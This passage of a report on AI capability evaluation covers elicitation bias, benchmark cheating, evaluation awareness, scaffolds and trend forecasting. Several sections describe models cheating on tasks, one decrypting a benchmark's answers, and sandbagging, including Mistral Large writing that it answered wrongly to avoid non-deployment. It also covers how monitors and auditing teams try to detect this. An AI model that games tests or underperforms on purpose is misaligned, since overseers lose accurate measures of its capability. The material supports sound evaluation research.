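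Discarding the runs in which the model cheated creates a selection effect. A model may cheat only when its honest attempt is going badly, in which case the remaining runs are the ones that went well and the score is too high. If it cheats in all six runs, the task drops out entirely.

This happened to several of METR's informative long tasks. The time horizon comes from a fitted curve and depends heavily on tasks the model often fails. When there are too few of these, the curve is fitted mainly to shorter tasks that the model usually solves, and the data barely limit how long the horizon could be. The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

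METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. The figures depend too much on which runs METR's reviewers recognise as cheating and how they treat those runs. Any cheating the reviewers miss would inflate even the strictest figure. METR also believes the prompts and task wording affect how often a model cheats, so another team might find a different rate.

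The test also has too few long tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable, and The Decoder reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks are that long. Two of the three estimates are far above this limit, and the interval around the third extends past it.

METR instead used the long-term trend and benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that Sol is not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

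Cheating in even a few runs can raise a model's score considerably. In November 2025, METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model. A monitor based on GPT-5 flagged 27 of 385 runs, and human reviewers confirmed cheating in 14 of them. Marking those 14 runs, about 4% of the total, as failures lowered the estimated time horizon by more than a quarter, from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes.

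The monitor had caught 95% of known examples from other models, but nearly half of its alarms here were false, so the human review was necessary. A new model may also cheat in ways that the known examples don't cover.

### Finding or remembering the answers

Testers can sometimes block the shortcut and run the task again, which comes closest to measuring what the model would do without cheating. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of web research. According to The Decoder, the model inferred that a question probably came from a benchmark, identified which one, and found and decrypted the answers to all 1,266 questions.

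Anthropic later improved its checks and flagged 11 unintended solutions in a configuration with several cooperating agents. It blocked the leaks and reran those questions. The model still got eight of them right, so the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Counting all 11 as failures would have lowered the score by about 0.9 points instead of 0.24. Rerunning is harder when the flaw is in the task itself, because testers must first fix the task and the model may then find another flaw.

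Answers found online often have little effect on the overall score. Briefly's *Search-capable AI agents may cheat on benchmark tests* describes a Scale AI study in which agents found published answers to about 3% of the questions on three benchmarks. When the researchers blocked the website hosting the answers, accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%, which changes the whole score by less than half a point. CAISI found successes due to cheating in at least 0.3% of the logs from Cybench, the set of hacking tasks. The problem can be much larger when every task has a public solution, as it was in Liu and Han's early runs on real software bugs.

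Memorised answers are harder to find because the model doesn't need to search for anything, so the transcript may look normal. If a model has memorised the answers to a share *c* of the tasks and would otherwise solve a share *p* of those, memorisation raises its score by

*c*(1 − *p*)

If a model has memorised 10% of the answers and its honest success rate is 60%, its score is 4 points too high. But testers rarely know the memorised share, *c*, and cutting off the internet doesn't reduce it.

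The best protection is to keep the tasks private. When METR tests open-weight models through a hosting company, it requires the company to retain no data, so that its private tasks don't leak. Keeping tasks private doesn't prevent developers from training on similar ones. METR expects that OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max directly on tasks much like those in SWE-bench Verified. Such training can teach real skills, but it may raise the benchmark score more than it improves the model's other software work.

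### Can models recognise a test?

Models are fairly good at distinguishing tests from real use when someone asks them to. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models transcripts from 413 evaluations and 333 real conversations or coding sessions. Each model's score was how often it rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real transcript. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Opus 4.6 highest, where guessing would give 0.5.

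This ability also has to be elicited. Li and colleagues selected the best questions for each model, because a fixed set lowered the result by up to 0.08 for some models. The results also depended on which model had written the real transcripts. All the models they compared judged sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 to be the most like real use. Because the researchers asked directly, the experiment doesn't show whether models consider or act on the possibility of a test when nobody mentions it.

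Models that appear to recognise an evaluation are sometimes only recognising an exam-like format. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 open-weight models, and the best scored 0.71 on the same kind of measure. On prompts that separated the format from the purpose, the best score fell to 0.62 and several models did no better than chance.

Nayan and colleagues also found that framing changes how models respond to harmful requests. On average across 35 models, compliance was 18.0% with the original wording, 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. Since compliance was lowest when the situation was described as real, the models weren't simply behaving better when they thought they were being tested.

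These experiments measure conduct, so the results don't carry over directly to capability. A model can refuse more often when it recognises a test, but recognising a test doesn't help it solve a problem beyond its ability. Recognition can raise a capability score if it leads the model to the answers, as on BrowseComp, or lower it if the model has a reason to do badly.

*In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that prompts designed to heighten models' awareness of being tested led them to underperform more, except in programming, where models said they intended to underperform but then wrote correct code. METR expected GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to recognise its tasks easily, yet the model's result matched both the trend and its other benchmark scores. There is little evidence so far that recognising a test substantially changes capability scores outside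 specially constructed experiments.

### Underperforming on purpose

Sandbagging can come from the developer or from the model. A developer might want a lower score to avoid restrictions on a dangerous model. Van der Weij and colleagues (2024), who first formalised the problem, showed that developers could prompt or fine-tune models to do badly on chosen capability tests while maintaining their general performance. The underperformance can also be precise. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment in which models were instructed to reach particular accuracies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Models that were better at following instructions were more susceptible.

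Models have also underperformed without an instruction to do so. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) told Mistral Large to do its best on school mathematics problems. The model then read a developer's note saying that it would not be deployed if it did too well. It solved 20 of 30 problems and wrote in its reasoning that it was answering wrongly to protect its deployment. Because the researchers planted the note and made sure the model read it, the experiment shows that a model can sandbag for this reason, but not how often models do so in ordinary tests.

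Reading the model's reasoning would have caught this case. METR looked for similar reasoning in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, using a monitor that had caught 79% of artificial examples. The monitor flagged 7 of 51 transcripts, and human reviewers dismissed all seven. A sample this small can't rule out occasional sandbagging. If the model had reasoned about underperforming in 5% of such runs, the check would still have had about a one in eight chance of finding nothing. The check would also miss sandbagging if the model didn't write down its reasons.

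Another possible sign is a score worse than guessing. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) takes this idea from psychologists' tests for faked memory loss. On 200 four-option questions, guessing gives 25% on average, and a score below about 19% suggests that the respondent knows the right answers and is avoiding them. The test didn't work on small language models. When told to underperform, Llama 3 8B chose the fifth or sixth answer option on 58% of questions instead of avoiding the correct one. Favouring certain positions gives a score near chance if the correct answers are spread evenly. A model that imitates a weaker one would also stay above the threshold.

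Tice and colleagues proposed a test that doesn't depend on the pattern of answers. They add random noise to a model's weights, which should harm an ordinary model but may disrupt sandbagging before it destroys the underlying skill. They try increasing amounts of noise with five random seeds and calculate

improvement ratio = best accuracy with noise / accuracy without noise

The ratio was between 1.00 and 1.14 for ordinary models and between 1.18 and 10.3 for sandbagging ones. Two noisy versions of Mistral Large solved all 30 problems. A classifier based on the ratio was right 96% of the time on models outside its training data.

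The gap between 1.14 and 1.18 is small, and choosing the best of hundreds of noisy versions can push an ordinary model's ratio above 1 by luck. Most of the sandbagging models were also following a prompt, and noise may just make a model worse at following it. Taylor and colleagues tried a variant of the method on two models trained to sandbag. The average ratio was 1.09 on tasks where the models were hiding ability and 1.04 on tasks where they weren't, and the two sets of ratios overlapped a lot. They had typically seen ratios of about 2 for models prompted to sandbag.

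### The auditing game

Taylor and colleagues tested detection under more realistic conditions. A red team prepared five models, two of which hid abilities unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were benign, but two of them had odd behaviours intended to arouse suspicion. A blue team had to identify the sandbaggers without knowing how many there were. It had up to 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and probe activations, then up to 80 more in which it could also train the models. The table shows the blue team's confidence that each model was sandbagging.

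| Model | Behaviour | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Hid ability on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Hid ability on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign, a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers in each phase. It wrongly accused all three benign models in the first phase and two of them in the second. Five models are too few to estimate general detection rates, and the scoring rules may have encouraged the team to exaggerate its confidence. Some of the mistakes are still informative. For example, the team suspected Yew because it expected a larger model to do better, but Yew was functionally a copy of the small model the team had as a trusted reference.

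Cedar fooled the team because the red team had trained it to imitate a real weaker model, so its mistakes looked natural. Deception probes responded strongly to Cedar, but they also responded to double negatives, and the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

Training on a single correct demonstration restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, although the team ran out of time to try it on Oak's hacking tasks during the game. The training also raised some benign models' scores, one of them by 10 points on GPQA Diamond, so the size of the increase is a poor measure of how much a model was sandbagging. On the hacking tasks, training raised Oak's score by about 35 points, but the password raised it by only 13.

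Taylor and colleagues recommend using this training to remove possible sandbagging instead of trying to prove that it occurred. This makes sense for estimating what a determined actor could achieve, because the cause of the underperformance doesn't matter. But the demonstration has to come from the right kind of task, since training Oak on other subjects left its hacking score unchanged. For open-ended research, testers may have no correct demonstration. A model that sandbags for its own reasons might also resist training better than these password-locked models did, for instance by performing well only when it recognises that it is being trained.

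## How is elicitation bias measured when the true capability is unknown?

Measuring elicitation bias directly would require knowing the target score, which nobody can observe for an ordinary model. Model organisms are an exception, because researchers know what they hid. Otherwise, testers can only compare results from one level of effort with results from a higher one, and they don't know how much ability remains undetected even with more effort. Evaluators often just call the result a lower bound, as Starace notes that METR did in its paper on time horizons. Several methods estimate the size of the shortfall, each against a different standard.

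### Sorting the failures

METR's elicitation guidelines distinguish spurious failures, which testers repair, from real failures, which they count, and from tradeoffs, where a fix helps on some tasks and hurts on others. Testers start with a development set of tasks, where they repeatedly try to remove the most common causes of failure. They can stop once they have dealt with every spurious failure and every other major type of failure, or after tackling the five biggest causes if new types keep appearing. They then run the final version on a separate test set, where they repair only spurious failures and any other type they had already decided to patch. METR hopes that a small, experienced team could do all this within a month.

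The result depends on how reviewers sort the failures. METR suggests that a spurious failure should be easy for an attentive person without special expertise to spot and correct, and that it should recur, mostly in the same direction. If a model always assumes that tasks are easier than they are, a little training can probably correct the habit, but if it errs in both directions, it lacks judgement. Missing knowledge counts as spurious only if adding the same text to every prompt would supply it. This rule guards against crediting a model with the testers' own knowledge, which would confuse eliciting a capability with teaching it. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) also warns about this confusion.

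Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 test tasks. Reviewers classify 15 of its 60 failures as spurious, 10 as tradeoffs and 35 as real. After fixes, the model solves 9 of the 15 spurious failures and 4 of the 10 tradeoffs.

| Treatment of failures | Score |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | 40% |
| Rerun spurious failures | 49% |
| Rerun spurious failures and tradeoffs | 53% |
| Count spurious failures as successes | 55% |
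| Count spurious failures and tradeoffs as successes | 65% |

The testers could report 53%, with a range from 49% to 65%. That range covers only the choice of treatment. Sampling error on 100 tasks adds about 10 points either way. A second reviewer might also sort the failures differently. If they moved 8 of the real failures into the spurious group and the model solved half of them on a rerun, the estimate would rise to 57%.

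The top of the range is too high for a best guess because it assumes that the model would have solved every task on which a fixable fault occurred. If these faults occurred at random, the model should solve the affected tasks about as often as the others, which is 40 out of 85, or 47%. Fixing the faults would then recover about 7 of the 15 tasks. Models probably give up more often on hard tasks, in which case the number recovered would be lower.

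A developer who wants a low score has an incentive to classify fixable failures as real ones, so METR proposes that outsiders read the transcripts and check the classification. Testers have discretion over exclusions and reruns but must not use it to lower the total score. If these changes lower the score significantly, METR treats that as evidence of gaming.

Unexpected failures on short tasks can also be a sign of poor elicitation. In its example evaluation protocol, METR (2024) sorts tasks into seven levels, each with tasks about four times as long as the level before. The time horizon is 4^*L*/60 hours, where *L* is the sum of the success rates across levels. One of METR's hypothetical agents solves only 70% of tasks that take several minutes and 60% of those that take up to an hour, but 20% of month-long ones. Its horizon is 2.8 hours, which METR says to treat as misleading because a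 capable agent should solve nearly all the short tasks. If better elicitation raised the success rates on those two short levels to 100%, the horizon would be 7.4 hours, even with no improvement on longer tasks.

Sorting a model's failures can't reveal a limitation that leaves no specific mistake in the transcript. METR's example is the lack of a technique that would improve the model's reasoning generally, much as reasoning training later did. The procedure may also be inconclusive. When METR tested OpenAI's o1, small changes to the scaffold still produced substantial gains and many of the remaining failures looked fixable, so METR could not give a confident upper bound on the model's capability in the time it had.

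### Treating elicitation as an experiment

AISI's structured protocol, published in July 2025, is a checklist for testing individual elicitation techniques. Researchers set a baseline, choose a type of analysis and run a pilot study. They also guard against data leakage and allow for differences between the tasks used for tuning and those used for testing.

For example, a team might test the hypothesis that a planning step raises success on hacking tasks by 5 percentage points over a plain ReAct baseline. A pilot study shows how noisy the comparison is. If the baseline solves about half the tasks and the two sets of results have a correlation of 0.5, the team needs about 780 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting that gain. With only 100 tasks, the team will probably fail to detect it.

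AISI's researchers report negative results as well as positive ones, partly so that colleagues don't repeat failed attempts. Reporting the failures also makes the successes easier to interpret. If researchers tested forty useless techniques, each at the usual 5% level, about one would show a significant improvement by luck, and a colleague who saw only that result would have no reason to doubt it.

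These practices make it more likely that a measured gap is real, but they don't account for techniques that nobody has tried. The protocol partly addresses this by relating elicitation to particular kinds of attacker with different levels of technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power. Testers can then compare a baseline with what a particular attacker could do, without knowing the model's maximum capability.

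In October 2025, AISI published *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, an analysis of what its agents did in 6,390 evaluation attempts, ten by each of nine anonymised models on each of 71 capture-the-flag tasks. Researchers read a sample of failed attempts, measured the length and composition of all the transcripts, and then used keyword searches and a language model to look for specific problems.

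One model, B4, did not engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts. It often wrote its refusals into the tool for submitting flags, which it called about 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The scoring software counted these refusals as wrong flags. Three other models called a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages, although the scaffold's instructions required a tool call in every message. On a sample of tasks they hadn't solved, 20–60% of their messages declared the task impossible, asked for more information or gave instructions to a nonexistent user. The newest models rarely did this.

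The analysis measures how much of a score is open to doubt, not how far the score is from the model's true capability. AISI acknowledges that it can't say whether the models would have solved more tasks with these problems fixed. That depends partly on how the refusals were spread across tasks, because AISI counted a task as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a task each time it tries. If it tried all ten times, it would solve 89% of the tasks. If it refused three of the ten attempts at every task, it would still solve 79%. But if it refused every attempt at 30% of the tasks, it would solve only 62%, with the same total number of refusals.

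Searching transcripts with a language model is fairly cheap. AISI paid about £30 to check 90 long, failed attempts for one type of statement, so checking all 6,390 attempts would cost at most about £2,000. The researchers only spot-checked the results. In later guidance, AISI tells evaluators to compare a sample of the model's results with human labels, and to use several annotators if the judgement is subjective.

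### When the effort curve goes flat

Testers who record every attempt can plot their best score against weeks of work or the number of setups tried. If the score stops rising with more effort, this is weaker evidence that they have reached the model's limit than if it stops rising with more tokens, because testers can buy more tokens but need a new idea to extend the effort curve.

If a team goes a month without large gains, METR considers this moderately good evidence that nobody else will find huge gains without a large effort. It cautions that the team may have been unlucky and missed a simple trick, and that general progress with agents may later make improvement much easier.

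A plateau in scores can be weak evidence that no better elicitation method exists. Suppose there is a 50% chance that some trick would add 15 points, and that a team has a 5% chance of finding it each week if it exists. The team would still have a 54% chance of missing an existing trick for twelve weeks, so twelve weeks without improvement lower the probability that it exists only from 50% to 35%. If three teams worked independently and all found nothing, the probability would fall to 14%, but real teams read the same papers and try many of the same ideas. The 5% is made up for this example, and testers would need some estimate of the real figure to infer an upper bound on capability from a plateau.

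### Picking the winner

An effort curve can also rise when nothing has worked. If testers try *K* equally good setups on the same tasks and report the best score, they will on average report

inflation = κ × SE × √(1 − *r*)

points too many. Here SE is the standard error of one score, *r* is the correlation between setups, and κ is the expected maximum of *K* draws from a standard normal distribution (1.54 for ten draws and 2.51 for a hundred). The table assumes a true score of 50% and a correlation of 0.5.

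| Equally good setups tried | Inflation on 100 tasks | Inflation on 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.1 points | 1.8 points |
| 10 | 5.4 points | 2.4 points |
| 20 | 6.6 points | 3.0 points |
| 50 | 8.0 points | 3.6 points |
| 100 | 8.9 points | 4.0 points |

The inflation grows quickly at first and then slowly, so a team could easily mistake a curve produced entirely by luck for real progress toward the model's limit.

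The error is smaller when the setups really differ, because the one with the best score is then more often the best setup. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), which studies AI systems that repeatedly choose among proposed changes to themselves, gives the overstatement as

(1 − *h*²) × σ × κ

where σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores and *h*² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences. (A further term, for error shared by all the candidates, averages zero on fresh tasks.) If ten setups have a σ of 5 points and half the variance is real, the best one will score about 7.7 points above the average, and half of that lead will be luck.

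Keeping a change only when the score goes up adds to the problem. If a change actually lowers the score by one standard error, it will still appear to help about one time in six. In those cases, its measured effect is too high by about 1.5 standard errors on average.

In practice, the inflation has usually been smaller than in the table. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) measured it for software that automatically searches for a good machine-learning model. Across 58 datasets, choosing the winner on the test data instead of separate validation data inflated accuracy by an average of 0.11 points with two candidates and 0.27 points with eighty. A simple theoretical bound predicted up to 1.30 points. The bound doesn't account for real differences between candidates or the similarity of their errors, which probably explains much of the gap.

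*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured larger effects when tuning prompts and small programs for eleven open-weight models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Scoring the best candidate on the same questions used to select it gave results 1.0 to 3.1 points above the paper's reference on average, and 5.2 points above it in the worst group.

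Most of that difference probably isn't luck. The reference is the score of a rule that picks candidates at random with a slight preference for higher-scoring ones. A candidate that scored 40% gets only 1.1 times the weight of one that scored 30%, so the reference is close to the average candidate's score, and the best candidate should beat it even without luck. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison mixes luck with real differences between candidates. They also tried choosing the best candidate on half the questions and scoring it on the other half, averaged over ten splits. Choosing and scoring on the same questions gave results only 0.7 to 0.9 points higher on average in each of the four combinations of subject and tuning method. This gap slightly overstates the inflation, because half the questions are a less reliable guide to which candidate is best.

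In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) found inflation of a similar size on a public leaderboard. They repeatedly drew a smaller sample of tasks and measured how far the winner's score on that sample exceeded its score on all the tasks. They then scaled this excess down to the full number of tasks to estimate the inflation. On SWE-bench Verified, which had 173 entries and 500 tasks, the two leading scores of 79.2% were about 0.9 points too high. The top score there rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

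With several hundred tasks, picking the winner seems to add about a point to the score. That is small compared with the largest scaffold effects, but enough to create many of the small improvements that developers announce. The inflation can be much larger on a test with a few dozen tasks. Scoring the winner on fresh tasks removes it, but holding back 25 tasks out of 100 gives the final score a standard error of 10 points. Repeatedly splitting the tasks, as Zhang and colleagues did, makes better use of a small test.

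### Converting a gain into training compute

A 10-point gain in mathematics and a 10-point gain in law may represent very different improvements. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Testers score a model trained with compute *C*, apply an enhancement such as a new tool, and score it again. They then estimate *C′*, the training compute a model without the enhancement would need to reach the improved score. The compute-equivalent gain is *C′*/*C*.

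Toolformer is a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It outperformed GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates, although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute. The gain on these tests was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold. For question answering, Davidson and colleagues compared Toolformer with OPT, which had used about 7 times as much compute, so this comparison shows only that the gain was equivalent to more than a 7-fold increase.

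They ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in the individual estimates. Most of the enhancements they reviewed had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. This is probably the research behind AISI's statement that elicitation can be worth five to twenty times more training compute.

The gain varies between tasks because extra training compute doesn't help equally with all of them. If each tenfold increase in compute adds *b* points to a score, an enhancement worth Δ points has a compute-equivalent gain of

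10^(Δ/*b*)

A 10-point improvement is equivalent to using about 3 times the compute if *b* is 20, and 100 times if *b* is 5. The estimates for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, vary widely by task. Davidson and colleagues estimated that its training was equivalent to more than 3,900 times the compute for following instructions and more than 130 times on some other language tests, but found no gain on many others. Ordinary pretraining probably does little to teach a model to follow instructions, so matching InstructGPT at this through pretraining alone would take an enormous amount of compute.

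A gain measured on one benchmark can't correct a score on another. It also describes only enhancements already tried, and gains don't necessarily multiply. Two enhancements that each give a fivefold gain may overlap and together give much less than a 25-fold gain. Eli and Joel tried to estimate how these gains grow over time for SaferAI, an AI risk assessment group. They concluded that the data were insufficient and that researchers needed experiments on how well enhancements combine.

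### Testing an old model again

The most direct way to find out how much an evaluation missed is to test the same model later with better methods. The model's weights don't change, so it can't have learned the answers in the meantime. The difference between the two scores is the gap relative to the newer methods. If the later success is genuine, this gap is a minimum estimate of what the first test missed.

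Public leaderboards produce many comparisons of this kind, because outside teams keep building scaffolds for the same model. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with a simple scaffold. The best public scaffold known to use the same model reached 62.2%. Sampling error and selecting the highest score explain only a few points of the 29-point gap. But the best scaffolds often used more compute and had instructions written for this benchmark, such as separate prompts for isolating a bug and writing tests. An attacker with a different task wouldn't benefit fully from those instructions.

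The CORE-Bench result was also a retest, since several of the models already had scores with the standard scaffold. Moving the four Claude models to Claude Code raised their scores by 14.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 19. Using that average to correct the next model's score would often make the score less accurate. The same correction would also have worked poorly for METR's time horizons, which Claude Code and Codex did not significantly improve.

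Retests come too late to inform the original release decision, and they can become impossible if a developer withdraws the model. Later scaffolds may also suit newer models better than older ones, as Claude Opus 4.1's lower score with Claude Code suggests. But retests are the only method here that can uncover a technique the original team didn't think of.

Researchers can also check a predicted ceiling against later results. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) used results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a retired public ranking of open-weight models, to estimate the highest accuracy attainable on various tasks. These ceilings generally held when the researchers evaluated newer models, but several models clearly exceeded the ceiling on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. Ceilings based on many teams' results may therefore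 be fairly reliable until a new training method arrives, such as reasoning training, which improved mathematics more than most subjects.

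## Does the bias cancel when models are compared or trends are fitted?

Evaluators who can't correct scores for elicitation bias can still compare models or fit trends accurately, but only if the bias is the same for every model. If a scaffold lowers every model's score by ten points, the differences between models are still correct. If testers always measure half of a model's true time horizon, the measured doubling time is still correct. But the bias often differs between models. In Starace's experiment, with all runs counted, Claude Haiku 4.5's scores on the harder questions differed by 20 points between its best and worst scaffolds, while GPT-5.5's differed by only 6.

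### What cancels in a comparison

In the decomposition used earlier, a score is the sum of the model's ability, the scaffold's general bias, an interaction between the two, and sampling error. When testers run models A and B in the same scaffold *s*, the general bias drops out of the difference:

score(A, *s*) − score(B, *s*) = ability(A) − ability(B) + interaction(A, *s*) − interaction(B, *s*) + sampling error

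Suppose model A's target score is 70% and model B's is 60%. A scaffold that lowers both by 10 points gives 60% and 50%, so A still leads by 10 points. If the scaffold also deletes notes that only A relies on, and this lowers A's score by another 12 points, the scores are 48% and 50%. B now appears better, and testing more tasks with the same scaffold would make that wrong conclusion look more certain.

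If A and B run in different scaffolds, even the general bias remains in the difference between their scores. Hardy and colleagues point out that such effects cancel only when the models share the same test conditions in the same proportions. Leaderboards often don't meet this requirement. In the data they took from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, 24 models attempted a small version of SWE-bench Verified, but 22 ran in only one of the two scaffolds.

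A shared bias can also change the size of a lead without changing the ranking. In statistical models of benchmark results, a scaffold usually shifts every AI model's log-odds of success by the same amount. If two AI models would score 95% and 90% with good elicitation, a scaffold that lowers both log-odds by 2 reduces their scores to 72% and 55%, so the lead grows from 5 points to 17.

Testers can look for an interaction by running both models in two scaffolds and checking whether A's lead changes. This takes more data than an ordinary comparison because the change in the lead combines the sampling error of four scores instead of two. With 500 tasks and the correlation of 0.5 assumed earlier, the standard error is about 2.2 points for the lead and about 3.1 for the change in the lead. Testers would need roughly 1,500 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point interaction.

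Small tests are too noisy to show whether the bias cancels. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, GPT-4o tied with Claude Haiku in one scaffold, tied with Claude Sonnet in another and came last in a third. But when the researchers reran Sonnet in one scaffold with nothing changed, it solved 13 of the 15 tasks instead of 11. That two-task difference is as large as the change in Sonnet's lead over Haiku between scaffolds.

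### Do rankings hold up in practice?

The most optimistic evidence comes from *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026), which analyses results from eight benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. It tests whether running an agent on some of a benchmark's tasks is enough to predict its result on all of them. The simplest method keeps only tasks that 30–70% of earlier agents solved, which cuts the number of tasks by 44–70%.

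In one test, he chose the tasks using every scaffold except one, then predicted the full results of agents built on the one he left out. With the best method for each benchmark, the average rank correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.92, and the predictions put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order. The predicted scores were less accurate, explaining 65% of the variation in the actual scores on average. On a web-browsing benchmark, they were less accurate than simply predicting the average score for every agent, although the rank correlation was still above 0.90.

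Ndzomga explains the difference with a simple equation:

new score = α × old score + β + ε

Rankings stay the same for any positive α and any β, provided that the leftover term ε is small. Predicting the score itself also requires the right α and β. A bias shared by all models is part of β, and any interaction between model and scaffold is part of ε. Ndzomga suggests that ε is usually small because a scaffold can rarely lift a weak model past a much stronger one, and because few scaffolds are tuned to one family of models. He acknowledges that his data can't distinguish these explanations.

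The experiment does not test whether bias cancels when models are compared. An agent here is a model and a scaffold together, and Ndzomga predicted each agent's full score from that same agent's results on the selected tasks. A scaffold that handicaps a model lowers both scores, so the prediction can be accurate even if the model would rank higher in another scaffold. A test would require predicting a model's rank in one scaffold from its rank in another. The selected tasks are also part of the full benchmark, which guarantees some correlation. Seven of the eight benchmarks had only two scaffolds.

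It is also unclear whether scaffolds caused the poor score predictions. When Ndzomga held out a random fifth of the agents instead of a whole scaffold, the predictions explained even less of the variation (54%). Most of the benchmarks had between 13 and 38 agents, so a fifth was only about three to eight agents, and the share of variation explained is erratic in groups that small.

Ndzomga's stable rankings are consistent with Hardy and colleagues' finding that benchmarks rank fixed combinations of model and scaffold much more reliably than the underlying models. The ranking of combinations is enough for a company choosing between finished products, but anyone claiming that one developer's model is more capable than another's needs a ranking of the models themselves.

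Using varied benchmarks makes the ranking of models more reliable. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the ranking's reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75, because advantages specific to one benchmark partly average out. However, if a particular scaffold gives a model an advantage on every benchmark, using more benchmarks doesn't remove it.

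### What a changing shortfall does to a trend

Let *q* be the share of a model's true time horizon that a test measures, and let *D* be a doubling time in months. Then

1/*D*(measured) = 1/*D*(true) + change in log₂ *q* per month

If *q* is constant, the last term is zero and the measured doubling time is correct. If *q* changes as newer models arrive, the measured trend is too slow or too fast. Suppose that true horizons double every six months, so they quadruple in a year:

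| Share measured, start to end of year | Growth in measured horizon | Measured doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Half throughout | 4 times | 6 months |
| From a half to a quarter | 2 times | 12 months |
| From a quarter to a half | 8 times | 4 months |

In the second case, the true horizon quadruples, while the measured horizon goes from half of the true value to a quarter of it. The measured horizon therefore only doubles, so progress looks half as fast as it is.

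Even if a test always measures the same share of the true horizon, it gives the wrong dates for when models pass a threshold. A test that always measures half of the true horizon will show models passing every threshold six months late, which matters if a safeguard depends on the threshold.

A change in *q* distorts a long trend less than a short one. If *q* halved over six years rather than one, testers would measure 11 doublings instead of 12 and estimate a doubling time of 6.5 months instead of 6. The distortion is much larger for forecasters who fit only the last year or two of data to find out whether progress is speeding up.

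The share of a model's capability that evaluations capture seems to vary. AISI's cyber time horizons grew faster with a larger token budget, so the smaller budget captured a falling share of what the newest models could do. Uneven elicitation effort can also make the share vary. Starace notes that for its original paper on time horizons, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of its models and did lighter elicitation for the others.

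### Two forecasts for the same benchmark

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, published in February 2025, made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation. It started from the gap described earlier, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified with the paper's simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one.

The researchers first fitted a straight line to show how the leading models' Elo ratings rise with release date. These ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. They then fitted an S-shaped curve that converts a rating into a benchmark score. The low forecast used 17 models in the simple scaffold, with at most 50 messages and 2 million tokens per task. The high forecast added results from public leaderboards, where nearly every entry used a different scaffold. Its slope therefore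 reflects improvements in both models and scaffolds.

| Forecast | Low elicitation | High elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified score in January 2026 | 54% | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified reaches 90% | January 2028 | March 2026 |
| Cybench score in January 2026 | 55% | 66% |
| Cybench reaches 90% | June 2027 | December 2026 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the choice of elicitation moved the forecast date for reaching 90% by almost two years. The Cybench forecasts are closer together, and the paper suggests this is probably because far fewer people had tried to improve scores on that benchmark. A small gap between two forecasts may therefore mean only that little elicitation has been done.

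Neither SWE-bench forecast for January 2026 was accurate. Claude Opus 4.5, which METR had measured by December 2025, scored 76.8% in the minimal mini-SWE-agent, 23 points above the low forecast. The best score on the leaderboard that Xu and colleagues analysed was 79.2%, 8 points below the high forecast. The forecasters had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative because they didn't account for models that reason at length before answering, but only the low forecast was too conservative.

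Models reached 90% well before the date in the low forecast. Later in 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 was tested on about 445 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and solved 93–95% of them in each of Liu and Han's three scaffolds, including the minimal one. Training on similar tasks may account for some of this rise.

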